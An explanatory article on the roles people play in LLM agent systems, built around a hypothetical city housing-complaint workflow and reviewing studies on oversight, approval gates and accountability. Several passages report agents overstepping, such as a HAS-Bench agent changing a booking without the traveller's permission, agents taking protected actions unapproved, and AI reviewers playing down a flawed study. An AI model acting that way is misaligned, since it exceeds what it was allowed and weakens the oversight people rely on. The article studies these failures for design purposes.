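# The role of people in LLM-based systems: feedback source, control point, validator or co-author

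## What the four roles are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. An LLM agent is software that uses such a model to work on a task. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, picks a next step, and calls a tool to carry it out, such as a web search, a database query or an email program. The model then receives the result and picks another step, and this repeats until the task ends. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent similarly, as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment.

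A multi-agent system combines several agents. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot queries a second agent with specialised medical knowledge before it answers. A human-agent system also involves people while the work is under way.

Those people do very different things. Baum and Laux point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that the usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator affects what the system learns without deciding about any individual applicant, whereas the manager can change the outcome for an applicant without necessarily changing the system. Anyone who has to put a person into such a system, or judge whether the person's presence helps, needs more specific terms.

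In a hypothetical example, a city uses agents to sort 1,000 housing complaints into themes and draft a report on them for the city council. The agents can also reply to tenants and change case records, for instance by marking a repair as done. A bad theme misinforms the council, and a repair wrongly marked as done may leave a tenant without heating. A person could intervene at several points, but someone who guards against wrong records may not prevent bad themes.

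### The survey by Zou and colleagues

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, is the first survey of this field. It first appeared in 2025, and the published version came out in a conference volume in July 2026. They define human-agent systems as frameworks in which people actively supply information, feedback or control while interacting with an LLM-powered agent, in order to improve performance, reliability and safety.

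The words "actively" and "during" separate these systems from older ones. In traditional human-in-the-loop machine learning, people contributed at fixed stages, typically by labeling data or correcting outputs, and developers mostly collected this input offline. In a human-agent system, a person can redirect the agent in ordinary language partway through a task, and the agent can adjust without retraining. The definition also excludes pure multi-agent systems, in which software alone handles decisions and coordination.

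According to the survey, people do three things. They provide clarification, meaning information that the agents lack or cannot reliably infer, such as login credentials, payment details, domain expertise or the meaning of an ambiguous request. They give feedback, which ranges from a simple rating to a detailed critique, a demonstration or a correction. They also keep control where the stakes are high, with the authority to override, redirect or halt an agent's actions.

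Zou and colleagues then sort collaboration into four kinds:

- **Delegation.** The person gives instructions at the start and the agent completes the task alone, as when an investor states a risk preference and an agent carries out the strategy.
- **Supervision.** The person watches the agent work, evaluates it in real time and steps in when it deviates. Remote operators who monitor a robot's planned movements are one of the survey's examples.
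- **Cooperation.** Person and agent each perform part of a shared task, like two people putting up a frame.
- **Coordination.** Person and agent arrange the timing and division of their work so that they do not get in each other's way. A cleaning robot that waits for people to leave the laboratory is coordinating with them.

The survey adds competition, and a mixture of competition and cooperation, for settings such as negotiation games. Collaboration is by far the most common.

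These categories describe how people and agents share the work, but they are less useful for telling people which decisions are theirs to make. The survey lists CowPilot, a browser extension in which an agent suggests steps on a website and a person can intervene, under supervision, delegation and coordination. That is probably a fair description, but a city officer whose job was described by the same three labels would still not know whether a reply to a tenant could go out without the officer's consent.

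### The argument for keeping people involved

Much the same team (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has also argued, in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, that such systems should come first. They object to an "autonomy-first" mindset, which treats less human involvement as progress in itself. Their criticism is aimed at autonomous agents, which perceive, reason and act in open-ended settings without human intervention. They give three reasons for caution: LLMs produce plausible falsehoods, they misinterpret instructions that leave too much unsaid, and existing law does not hold an autonomous agent formally accountable when it causes harm, so the developer and deployer can each blame someone else.

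The position paper puts the trade-off in a formula:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

U is the usefulness of the system, V the value of a successfully completed task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of the people involved and C_e the cost of errors. The best level of human involvement, h*, is the level that maximizes U. If a city officer reads every reply before it goes out, C_h rises, but the reading is worthwhile if fewer wrong replies and more good ones outweigh the officer's time. In these terms, critics who call people slow, expensive and inconsistent are talking about C_h and S. Zou and colleagues concede much of this, since they expect h* to fall as AI improves.

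So the argument from reliability will hold only for a time, as its proponents themselves say. The argument from accountability is more durable, because someone must answer for even a rare mistake.

Another limit of the formula is that it treats involvement as an amount, as does the Human Agency Scale, the survey's five-level measure of how much human involvement a task needs. An hour spent rating themes may cost the city the same as an hour spent approving record changes, but the first is for improving themes and the second is for stopping wrong records, so one can't replace the other. No one can say how much human involvement is best without first specifying what people will be involved in.

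### Four things a person can act on

The four roles differ in what the person acts on. A feedback source acts on the agents' later behaviour, a control point on a particular action, a validator on a finished result, and a co-author on the interpretation of the material. No single source divides the field this way. The division is a way of reading the literature, and it is useful only if it separates jobs that other vocabularies group together.

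A **feedback source** is a person who gives ratings, corrections or guidance that the agents use to change their later work. Somebody else, or nobody, decides what leaves the system. In the housing case, a caseworker tells the agents that they keep filing mould under "cleaning", and the agents sort the remaining complaints differently.

A **control point** is a person who can approve, refuse, alter or stop an action before or while it happens. In the city, this is an officer who can block a reply to a tenant or a change to a case record. Baum and Laux describe two ways to build this role, which they call a gate and a switch. With a gate, no action happens until the person approves it, while a switch lets the process run unless the person interrupts it. A gate is level 5 on an established scale of automation, where the computer acts if the person approves. A switch is level 6, where the person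 has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind, although they are adjacent on the scale. For example, if the officer goes home early, replies have to wait if there is a gate but are sent anyway if there is a switch.

The **validator** accepts or rejects a finished result against a standard. Before the report goes to the council, an analyst compares it with the complaints and sends it back if the themes or counts don't match.

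Validation is a separate role here because it decides whether anyone uses the result. It is usually treated as part of feedback or control, but it fits badly in both. Zou and colleagues list evaluation after a task as one phase of feedback, and note as its drawback that it has "no impact on completed task". That is true of a rating that helps an agent do better next time, but not of a validator, whose refusal keeps the completed report from the council. Control concerns what an agent is about to do or is already doing, and a report can be wrong even if every action that produced it was harmless. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for human-agent systems, likewise treats authorising a sensitive action and reviewing an artefact as separate reasons to involve a person.

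A **co-author** helps form the questions, categories and conclusions rather than only reacting to them. In the housing case, a researcher reads complaints alongside the agents, proposes that "slow repairs" and "landlord does not answer" are one problem, and writes part of the findings. This role concerns interpretive authority, the right to decide what the material means, including which categories to use. A person can be a co-author without running the process. In *CoWriter* (2026), a system for joint writing, the lead co-author is an agent. It guides the work through a sequence of activities adapted from expert methods for human co-authoring, while the person shapes perspectives, steers the narrative and verifies claims.

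Clarification is not a separate role. An agent may ask a person in any of the four roles for a missing fact, such as whether two street names refer to the same estate, and providing that fact does not determine what else the person may decide.

Other papers divide the roles differently. Feng and colleagues name five roles for a user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and order them by how much the agent does without the user. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) also names five, but they are operator, maintainer, reviewer, coordinator and auditor. The two lists do not map neatly onto each other or onto the four roles. Feng and colleagues' consultant, for example, is mostly a feedback source, giving feedback and direction, but is also a control point because they can pause the agent. One person can hold several roles in the same system,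 and a job title may cover two or three, so the roles are best read as descriptions of what someone is doing at a given moment.

### Responding and producing

In three of these roles, the agents produce something and the person responds to it, while in the fourth, co-author, the person also produces something. The feedback source comments on a sorted batch, the control point on a proposed reply, and the validator on a draft.

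People in these roles are likely to question different things. Because the themes came with the draft, an analyst who validates the housing report can confirm that every complaint under "repairs" mentions a repair and never ask whether the tenants were really writing about landlords who ignore them. A strict standard would help the analyst catch misfiled complaints, but catching a misconceived theme would take a different standard or a different role.

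In much of the research, people respond to what agents do. Zou and colleagues counted types of feedback across 61 papers and found guidance, such as instructions, demonstrations and critiques, in 63.9% of them, more than any other type. They conclude that the field views people mainly as directors, but elsewhere in the same survey they complain that most studies are centred on the agent and reduce people to "passive evaluators". The two statements can both be right, because the count records what kind of message people send, while the complaint is about whose work the messages concern. A person's instructions can all be about what the agents are making. As a remedy, they propose agents that watch people work and coach them, which would make the exchange run in both directions but would not by itself give anyone a say in the categories.

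The word "collaboration" also doesn't tell us which role people have. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) sorts AI coding tools by who starts a proposed change to a program and who approves it. It calls a tool a "Collaborator" when the agent starts more than 90% of the changes and people still control review and acceptance, which makes those people validators. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in science, uses the term human-agent collaboration wherever agents contribute to the work and human decisions remain relevant to the final scientific output, so a single sign-off at the end could qualify.

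Setting goals is harder to classify. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a general shift in which people do less of the work themselves and instead define goals, evaluate outcomes and intervene when necessary. Someone who defines a goal acts before the agents have produced anything, so they are not quite responding to the agents' work. Whether defining a goal amounts to co-authorship depends on what the goal contains. The instruction "Sort these complaints and keep tenants' names out of the report" leaves the interpretation to the agents, but a housing officer who reads a few hundred complaints and gives the agents a list of eight themes has already done part of the analysis.

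### Oversight and accountability

Two further terms apply to all four roles, and people often use them interchangeably. Oversight is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to change what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, and adds that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. An approval button provides at most the control, so Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is not an overseer, even though nothing can happen without the click.

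Accountability is the duty to explain and defend a result to others and to bear the consequences if it is wrong. In the standard definition, which *No One to Blame* (2026) takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an actor owes a forum an explanation and justification, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the forum the same powers to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. For the housing report, the forum might be the council, a tenant or a court.

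A person can have oversight without accountability. Suppose the city hires a technician to watch the agents overnight and stop them if replies start going to the wrong addresses. The technician has oversight, but the council will call on the head of the housing department to defend the city's replies.

The reverse arrangement is more troubling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 of an agent's proposals a day and approved freezes based on an attribute the system had only inferred. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds per proposal. The book holds that the organisation must put oversight in place as a control and remains accountable whatever the reviewer decides. In practice, the reviewer may still be blamed. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role is to absorb responsibility for a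 failure without the authority or information to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of structures that give people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

This weakens the claim in Zou and colleagues' position paper that a human supervisor makes accountability "more straightforward", because an organisation can often designate that person as the responsible party. A supervisor does make it easier to name someone, but the example of the reviewer with 96 seconds suggests that the named person may have been unable to do anything.

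People may still have to answer for what they did not watch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group head whose agent handles dozens of messages and appointments an hour. She cannot read them all without defeating the point of having the agent, but she can set its rules and limits beforehand, say when it must refer a matter to her, and afterwards inspect what it did and revise the rules. The paper argues that if the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she owes an explanation, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. It treats blame as a separate matter that needs a further argument. The head of the city's housing department could be in the same position, but the reviewer with 300 proposals is not, unless somebody also gave that reviewer a say in the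 rules and time to inspect the results.

Accountability also matters when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Liang and colleagues observe that a system can produce a seemingly correct output and still fail to preserve human accountability. If a council member asks why the housing report has no theme for discrimination, an accurate count of the themes it does have won't answer the question. The city needs someone who can explain how the themes came about.

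## Deciding which role a person should have

A person who guards against wrong records may not prevent bad themes, so the designer of the housing system has to choose a person's role separately for each decision. Asking one person to "oversee the system" leaves most decisions without anyone suited to them.

Deciding which role a person should have starts with a list of the decisions that notes who prepares each one and who may settle it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a way to write this list by separating the activity (the work itself), the actor (the person or agent who does it) and the authority (the right to turn a proposal into a decision). An agent called a "critic", for instance, may find a flaw in a hypothesis but have no power to stop the work. In Co-Scientist, a system for scientific research, agents generate and rank hypotheses, but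 a human scientist selects which ones go on to experiments. Authority also depends on the action, because someone who may recommend a step may not be allowed to approve or stop it.

### Five questions for each decision

Five questions then help to settle the role. They combine advice from several sources, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

1. Who holds the missing information? If a tenant or caseworker knows something the agents can't find out, the agents need a way to ask. A single fact requires only clarification. Knowledge that people find hard to write down in advance, such as what makes a summary useful, requires a feedback source who can react to examples.
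2. Can anyone undo the action? If nobody can, or if the harm would arrive before the correction, the decision needs a control point, and a gate is safer than a switch.
3. Does the result have a right answer that someone can check? If so, ordinary software should do as much of the checking as it can and a validator should do the rest. If not, a validator can still compare the result with its sources but can't certify that it is correct.
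4. Might the question itself change? Someone who may only accept or reject answers has no way to replace the question. If reading the complaints could change what the city wants to know, the decision needs a co-author.
5. Who must defend the outcome? That person should hold the role or choose who holds it, and must be able to see the evidence.

The answers sometimes point to different roles. The designer can then split the decision or assign two people to it, but the second question should take priority because a person in a later role can't repair an irreversible action. The answers may also show that a decision doesn't need a person. Zheng and colleagues accept that mostly autonomous work may suit tasks that are narrow, low-risk and easy to verify.

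The fifth question is the one most easily answered on paper but not in practice. Zheng and colleagues call a human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. They add that whoever selects the options has influence even without formal authority. If the agents show the head of housing three possible themes, the head will probably choose one of them, even with the power to reject them all. The framework is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues say its proposals still need testing in real research.

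### The housing decisions

For the city, the five questions might give the following assignments.

| Decision | Answers that settle it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| File a complaint under an existing theme | Caseworkers know how tenants describe problems; anyone can refile a complaint | Feedback source |
| Send a reply to a tenant | Nobody can unsend it | Control point |
| Mark a repair as done | A tenant may go without heating before anyone corrects the record; only the tenant or the contractor knows the facts | Control point, with clarification from the tenant or contractor |
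| Count the complaints under each theme | Software can recount them | Nobody, or a validator for spot checks |
| Choose the themes | There is no single right answer; reading may change the question; the head of housing must explain the choice | Co-author |
| Release the report to the council | The report must match the complaints, and the council may act on it | Validator |

The repair records show why the first question matters even when the second seems to have settled the role. An officer at a desk has no more information than the agents about whether the plumber came. If the city gives the officer only an approval button, the officer can only judge whether the change looks plausible. The approval step becomes useful once the request includes the contractor's confirmation or a reply from the tenant.

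If every reply needed approval, a thousand complaints could produce a thousand requests, and approval fatigue would set in long before the last one. The city could send simple acknowledgements without review and require approval only for replies that promise or refuse something.

*Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection* (Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo, 2026) describes how researchers at Google decided how much of an internal survey's analysis to automate. The survey covered more than 100 workplace tools and produced about 10,000 pieces of qualitative data each time it ran. At each stage of the analysis, the researchers considered how much damage a mistake of interpretation would do and how hard it would be to check the AI's work. They used less automation when the risk was high or the work was hard to check.

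The researchers were co-authors at the start and end of the analysis and validators in between. They first wrote the codebook, the list of categories, and coded 100 comments as examples. The AI coded the next 900, and the researchers checked every one. Using these checked comments as a model, the AI then coded most of the data largely on its own, recording for each comment the clue in the text and the reasoning behind the code. Finally, the AI proposed groups of comments with supporting quotations, while the researchers connected the themes and wrote the account.

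The city could follow the same sequence, but it has too few complaints to keep the same proportions. Google's researchers had coded or checked 1,000 comments before the largely automatic stage began, and the city has only 1,000 complaints in total. At a minute each, a city researcher could read all of them in about 17 hours, and would then know the material well enough to question the themes.

One fault in the Google workflow bears on the fourth question. When the AI repeatedly had difficulty with an ambiguous category, the system did not alert anyone that the category might be wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it should report low confidence and ask whether the researchers want new codes. They don't compare this workflow with another, so their case illustrates careful reasoning about roles but doesn't show that the resulting themes were better.

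### Scales of automation and agency

People were grading the division of work between humans and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and considered the operator's job at different degrees of automation. The ten-level scale that goes back to their report runs from a person who does everything unaided to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. At level 4, which Zhou and colleagues chose for proposing themes, the computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person. The gate and the switch are levels 5 and 6.

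In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They let each function have its own level of automation instead of giving the whole system one level. The city could then automate complaint collection almost fully but record changes hardly at all.

Newer scales start from the person. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has these five levels:

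- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

HAS-Bench uses the same levels but labels them A1 to A5. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not a better one. They surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, and H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 45.2% of the occupations. They also asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible for each task. The experts' agreement was 0.511 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so specialists can differ noticeably over the right level for the same task.

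Even if everyone agreed on the level, they would still not know which role the person should have. At H4 the agent needs human input, but that input might be a tenant's address, a criticism of a draft or permission to send it. A neighbour could supply the address, while only an authorised officer could give the permission. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration a task would need, but a designer cannot tell from an answer of "considerable" whom to hire or what to put on the screen.

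The five user roles of Feng and colleagues come closer, because each has its own set of controls. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the same model, tools and computer throughout.

| User role | What the user can do | Nearest of the four roles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent when needed | Co-author |
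| Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out tasks, changes the agent's work or takes it over | Co-author and control point |
| Consultant | Comments, requests changes and pauses the agent, but may be unable to edit its work or take over | Feedback source, with some control |
| Approver | Supplies credentials, removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Control point |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down | Control point, with only an emergency switch |

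The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent that could write the whole report alone may still ask the user about each step because its developers designed it to. But none of the five roles is a validator, because the list describes what a user can do while the agent works. A city that chose its roles from this list might not give anyone the authority to reject the finished report.

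Feng and colleagues also propose a test for finding an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then advice, and continues until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This shows the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed. The test would help with the first and third of the five questions, but not the last. Even if an agent passed every trial alone and was rated at the highest level of autonomy, the council would still want someone to explain the report.

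### HAS-Bench and the kinds of involvement

*HAS-Bench* (July 2026) tested both how much people take part and in what way. It represents a system as a graph whose nodes are people and agents. Each node has responsibilities, permissions and limits on what it can see, and the links specify who may question, supervise or interrupt whom. In the housing system, a question about mould would go to the caseworker and a request for approval to the officer, instead of both going to whoever was at the screen.

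People in the graph take part through three channels. Clarification changes the input, feedback changes the output, and control decides whether, how and by whom an action happens. The effect of a message determines its channel. "Do not send that message" is control if it blocks an outgoing message, while a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. No channel corresponds to co-authorship, and a validator's refusal would have to count as feedback or control, so the results apply mainly to feedback sources and control points.

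The team selected 301 of 2,749 existing test tasks and adapted them into 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecom, airline, coding, research and bargaining. In one airline task, a traveller wants the cheapest economy flights a day later. The agent working alone keeps the original business cabin and changes the booking without permission. When it can consult the traveller, it asks about the cabin, confirms the flights and gets approval before changing anything. The team chose and adapted tasks to give people something to contribute, so the average benefit of involving them is probably larger than in a random sample of office work.

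In the main experiment, five models attempted the tasks at A1, with no human contact, and at A3, where the agent could use all three channels and the person mainly answered its requests. On average, the models solved 8.4 percentage points more of the tasks at A3. On the 35 tasks built around authorisation, safety rose by 26.9 points. A task counts as safe if the agent takes no protected action without approval, so the increase means that agents obtained permission more reliably. The score does not measure whether the permission was wise, and a person who approved a harmful action would not lower it.

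The averages also combine very different results. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success in research rose from 13.3% to 66.7% (4 to 20 of 30 tasks) with a person's help, but in the airline domain it fell from 16.1% to 9.7% (5 to 3 of 31). The published rates imply that, with help, the agent solved two new airline tasks but failed four of the five it had solved alone. Yet its average score for partly completed work on the same tasks rose from 46.4 to 56.9. A difference of two tasks is too small to prove that a person's help does harm in airline bookings, but it means the gain in research can't be treated as typical.

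Some agents could not use people's help. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, gained nothing on average, and it solved only 1.7% of the coding tasks even though people took 41.4% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 86.7% of the research tasks but passed none. People took only 10.9% of the steps in those tasks, the lowest share for any model in any domain. The team concludes that the agent settled on its own answer too early, without engaging the person. Choosing the right role for a person may therefore not help if the agent doesn't ask for their input.

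The next comparison, between A3 and A4, used GPT-4.1 on coding and research. Success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. Across both, A4 rescued 27 tasks that had failed at A3 and broke 13 that had succeeded. In research alone, it rescued eight and broke seven. The team attributes the losses to input that came too early or distracted the agent. On the scale, A4 means that a person leads the work, but in this test the person volunteered prepared information once, at a fixed moment. The result is therefore more about the timing of unrequested help than about human leadership.

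The most useful experiment for choosing a role tested each channel separately, again with GPT-4.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent failed alone but solved with each channel. For authorisation, it shows the percentage completed without an unapproved protected action.

| Why the task needed a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
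| The person held facts the agent lacked | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| The request left a requirement unstated | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| An action needed authorisation | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |
| Several people had a say | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| The work needed repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changed along the way | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Clarification worked best when something was missing at the start. It clearly beat feedback when requirements were unstated, which suggests that an agent should ask what would make a result acceptable before drafting it. Feedback worked best when people had to reconcile demands or check work in stages. Neither could replace control for authorisation. Without control, roughly half the tasks included a protected action that nobody had approved.

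In five of the six rows, one channel alone did better than all three together, though some of these gaps are tiny (97% and 100% differ by about one task in 35). The exception is the row for tasks whose goal changed. It covers at most 18 tasks, so all three channels together beat feedback alone by two tasks or fewer. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that a designer who is unsure should open every channel.

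A further experiment kept the level, tasks and permissions fixed and varied only the simulated person's personality, using three in each domain. The success rate varied by 63.0 percentage points in bargaining, 33.4 in research and 21.8 in coding, but by less than 7 in each of the three service domains. Outcomes could therefore differ greatly even though the share of steps taken by people changed by at most four percentage points in any domain.

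All the people in these experiments were simulated. In the main runs, GPT-4.1 played them and also graded the work. A simulated officer has no other duties, doesn't get bored and won't start approving requests without reading them. The results can show which kind of input helps an agent when a cooperative respondent provides it, but not whether city staff would keep providing it. Human reviewers examined 79 of the scenarios, and 91.1% of their assessments were passes. This supports the realism of the tasks but is little evidence that the simulated people behaved realistically.

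The agents are also from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably solve more of the tasks alone, which would reduce the benefit of involving a person, although they might also make better use of the person's answers. The exact gains should therefore not guide a decision made today. The reasons for asking a person are likely to last longer, because even a much better model would still need information about a traveller's preferences to choose the right flight.

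### Human gates in economic research

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied where to place human decisions in a system that carries out economic research. Its agents take a dataset, propose a question, design a study, estimate the results and write a paper. The system had two versions, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the constrained version, a person decides at three gates: which question to pursue, whether the identification strategy (the argument for reading a statistical link as cause and effect) is sound, and whether to publish. Fixed code handles data preparation and estimation. In the unconstrained version, the language model writes that code itself and there are no gates.

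The first two gates are control points because the person decides what the agents do next, and at the third the person is a validator. The researcher must choose the question and approve the strategy before seeing any estimates, so they can't favour a question because its answer looks exciting. People can still change the question freely until the results arrive, which partly answers the worry that it may change.

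The main experiment had 200 runs, split equally between the two versions and across four datasets. Three expert reviewers checked for critical failures such as an unworkable question, invented references or conclusions that the estimates did not support. They found at least one in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The gap was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China (88% against 16%) and narrowest for a survey of older Chinese adults (64% against 20%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people add most where the data are least familiar to the model. They estimated familiarity roughly, from the number of medical publications that mention each dataset, and describe the pattern as suggestive.

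Much of the result depends on how failures were counted. If the person at a gate refused to approve a flawed study, the run counted as a contained failure, not a failed run. Runs of the unconstrained version could not be counted this way. The identification strategy was not credible in 35% of the constrained runs, yet only 16% counted as failures, so the rule must have made a considerable difference. The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but a person who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how much good research the gates let through.

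In one case, a human approval gate stopped a flawed study. The agents proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. That comparison works only if the two groups had similar trends before the scheme began, and a coded test showed that they did not. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and treated a smaller sample as a possible fix. Later rounds of review presented the problem as a reason not to publish, and the researcher refused to approve the study.

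Another 80 runs on two of the datasets help to separate the effects of the gates and the fixed code. With both, 20% of runs failed. Without the gates the rate was 35%, without the fixed code it was 45%, and without either it was 70%. Removing the code raised the failure rate more than removing the gates, which supports the advice under the third question to let software handle whatever it can check or calculate. But each figure rests on 20 runs, so the difference between 35% and 45% is two runs. The gates also came with approval agents that the unconstrained version lacked, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the people.

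The paper also includes a formula for dividing a researcher's limited attention between a gate on one part of the work and general supervision of the whole:

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ × n × ψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here λ* is the best share of attention for the gate, n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates, and χ describes how closely their quality clusters. The terms ψ_A and ψ_Z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general supervision, respectively. If χ is 2, ψ_A is 4 and ψ_Z is 2, about 35% of the attention should go to the gate with one candidate and about 75% with five. If χ × n × ψ_A is no greater than ψ_Z, the best share is zero and the work needs no gate there.

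The formula makes explicit that gates are not always worthwhile, but nobody has measured its terms for a real office, and the result depends on an assumed cost of coordinating many candidates. Like the formula for the best level of human involvement, it calculates an amount, in this case how much attention the researcher should spend at a gate after someone has decided that a gate is the right device.

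Gates can also add a lot of computation. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) compared a gated workflow for economic theory with a plain request to an AI assistant on five tasks. The gated workflow used between 4.6 and 18 times as much of the usage allowance. The plain request scored slightly higher on two measures, how well the theory corresponded to reality and whether it made testable predictions, because its broader models sometimes kept more institutional detail. Five tasks are too few to judge gates. The difference in usage also complicates the comparison because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, extra computation can improve a result by itself. They recommend giving both arrangements the same model and a similar budget that includes the checking.

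### When the agent calls on the person

There is reason to hesitate before adding a person at all. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better at the task alone, and often made results worse when the AI was better. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from this finding in *Human Tool* and suspect that the losses come partly from how people usually organise such work, with a person in charge of planning and checking even when the AI could do both better.

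Later experiments don't settle whether a person and an agent together do better than a competent person alone. HAS-Bench and the economics experiment both compare agents with and without people, but neither includes people working without agents, so they can show only whether adding a person improves on the agent alone.

Tang and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement by having the agent run the work and call on the person much as it would call a search tool. Before the session, each participant fills in a questionnaire, which the system uses to build a profile of their capabilities, information and authority. The agent divides the task into small steps and asks for help when a step needs human judgement or creativity, private knowledge or preferences, or someone's permission. These conditions overlap with the first and fifth questions above, but the agent checks them during the work, whereas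 a designer would consider them beforehand.

Of the study's 32 participants, half planned trips and half wrote story outlines. Each participant worked once with this system and once with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o. Travel planning accuracy was 86.7% with the system and 72.7% with the chat assistant. Stories written with the system received an average score of 68.4 from an automatic grader, compared with 58.6 for those written with the chat assistant, and human raters also preferred them. Participants reported less mental effort with the system when writing stories, but the reduction for travel planning was too uncertain to count as a finding.

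The study complements HAS-Bench because its participants were real people, but they were aged 21 to 35, worked for 15 minutes at a time and faced no serious consequences. The new system also guided and encouraged them as it asked questions, so better questioning may explain much of the improvement, regardless of who was formally leading. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues propose adding checkpoints that make the user's control more explicit.

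In the housing system, this arrangement would work well for supplying missing facts and preferences. An agent that reaches an unclear complaint could ask a caseworker what "the usual problem with the lift" means, and the caseworker would not have to watch it handle the other 999 complaints. The arrangement would work less well for the themes, because the agent would decide which questions about them were worth asking.

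Relying on the agent to ask for permission would be a poor way to protect the repair records. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may have trouble recognising which actions are consequential, and an agent that overlooks the need for permission will not ask for it. The city should therefore set up the records software so that no repair can change to "done" without the officer's approval, whether or not the agent requests it.

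## Setting up a person as a source of feedback

The caseworker in the housing system can influence how the agents file the next complaint, but can't stop a record from changing. Suppose a tenant writes that the bathroom fan is loud all night and the walls are still wet. The agents file the complaint under noise, and the caseworker comments, "This is about damp, not noise." The comment's effect depends on what kind of feedback the system accepts, how much of the output the comment covers, when it arrives and how it changes the agents.

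### Type, grain and timing

Zou and colleagues distinguish four types of feedback. In the housing system they would look like this:

| Type | What the caseworker does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Marks the filing as wrong | Quick to give and easy to collect | Doesn't show what to change |
| Corrective | Changes "noise" to "damp" | Shows the right result | Takes more effort |
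| Guidance | Explains that a noisy fan in a wet room is a damp problem | Can apply to complaints nobody has read yet | Works only if the explanation is clear |
| Implicit | Moves the complaint to the damp team's queue without comment | Adds no work | The agents have to guess the reason |

The comment "damp, not noise" is corrective. It fixes how one complaint was filed but gives no reason, so the agents might conclude that every complaint about a fan is about damp. If the caseworker added "because the fan isn't drying the room", the comment would become guidance.

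Such detail can make a large difference. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge and let them retry the ones they failed. Models that started afresh each time, with no feedback, eventually met 36.5% of the requirements they had missed at first. Models that were told only that their answer had failed did no better, at 34.4%. The figure was 36.8% with critiques from a language model that didn't know the marking criteria, and 73.8% with critiques from one that did. A bare verdict was more useful in programming, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 could often work out why its code had failed. The critics were language models, but the result suggests that a caseworker should know the city's filing rules and mention the relevant one.

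The grain of feedback is the amount of output that one comment covers. A single rating for a batch of 50 filings takes seconds, but it doesn't show the agents which filings lowered it. Comments on individual filings are more precise but take much longer.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Before the task, the caseworker can prevent errors by giving a few examples of each theme, but must guess which complaints will cause trouble. Feedback during the task can improve the rest of the batch if someone is available when the agents need an answer. Feedback afterwards interrupts nobody and can draw on all the results, but it won't fix the finished report unless someone runs the work again. The city could combine these by giving the agents a few borderline examples, then having the caseworker correct the first 50 filings one by one before the agents continue.

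### Targeted and global feedback in AMBIPOM

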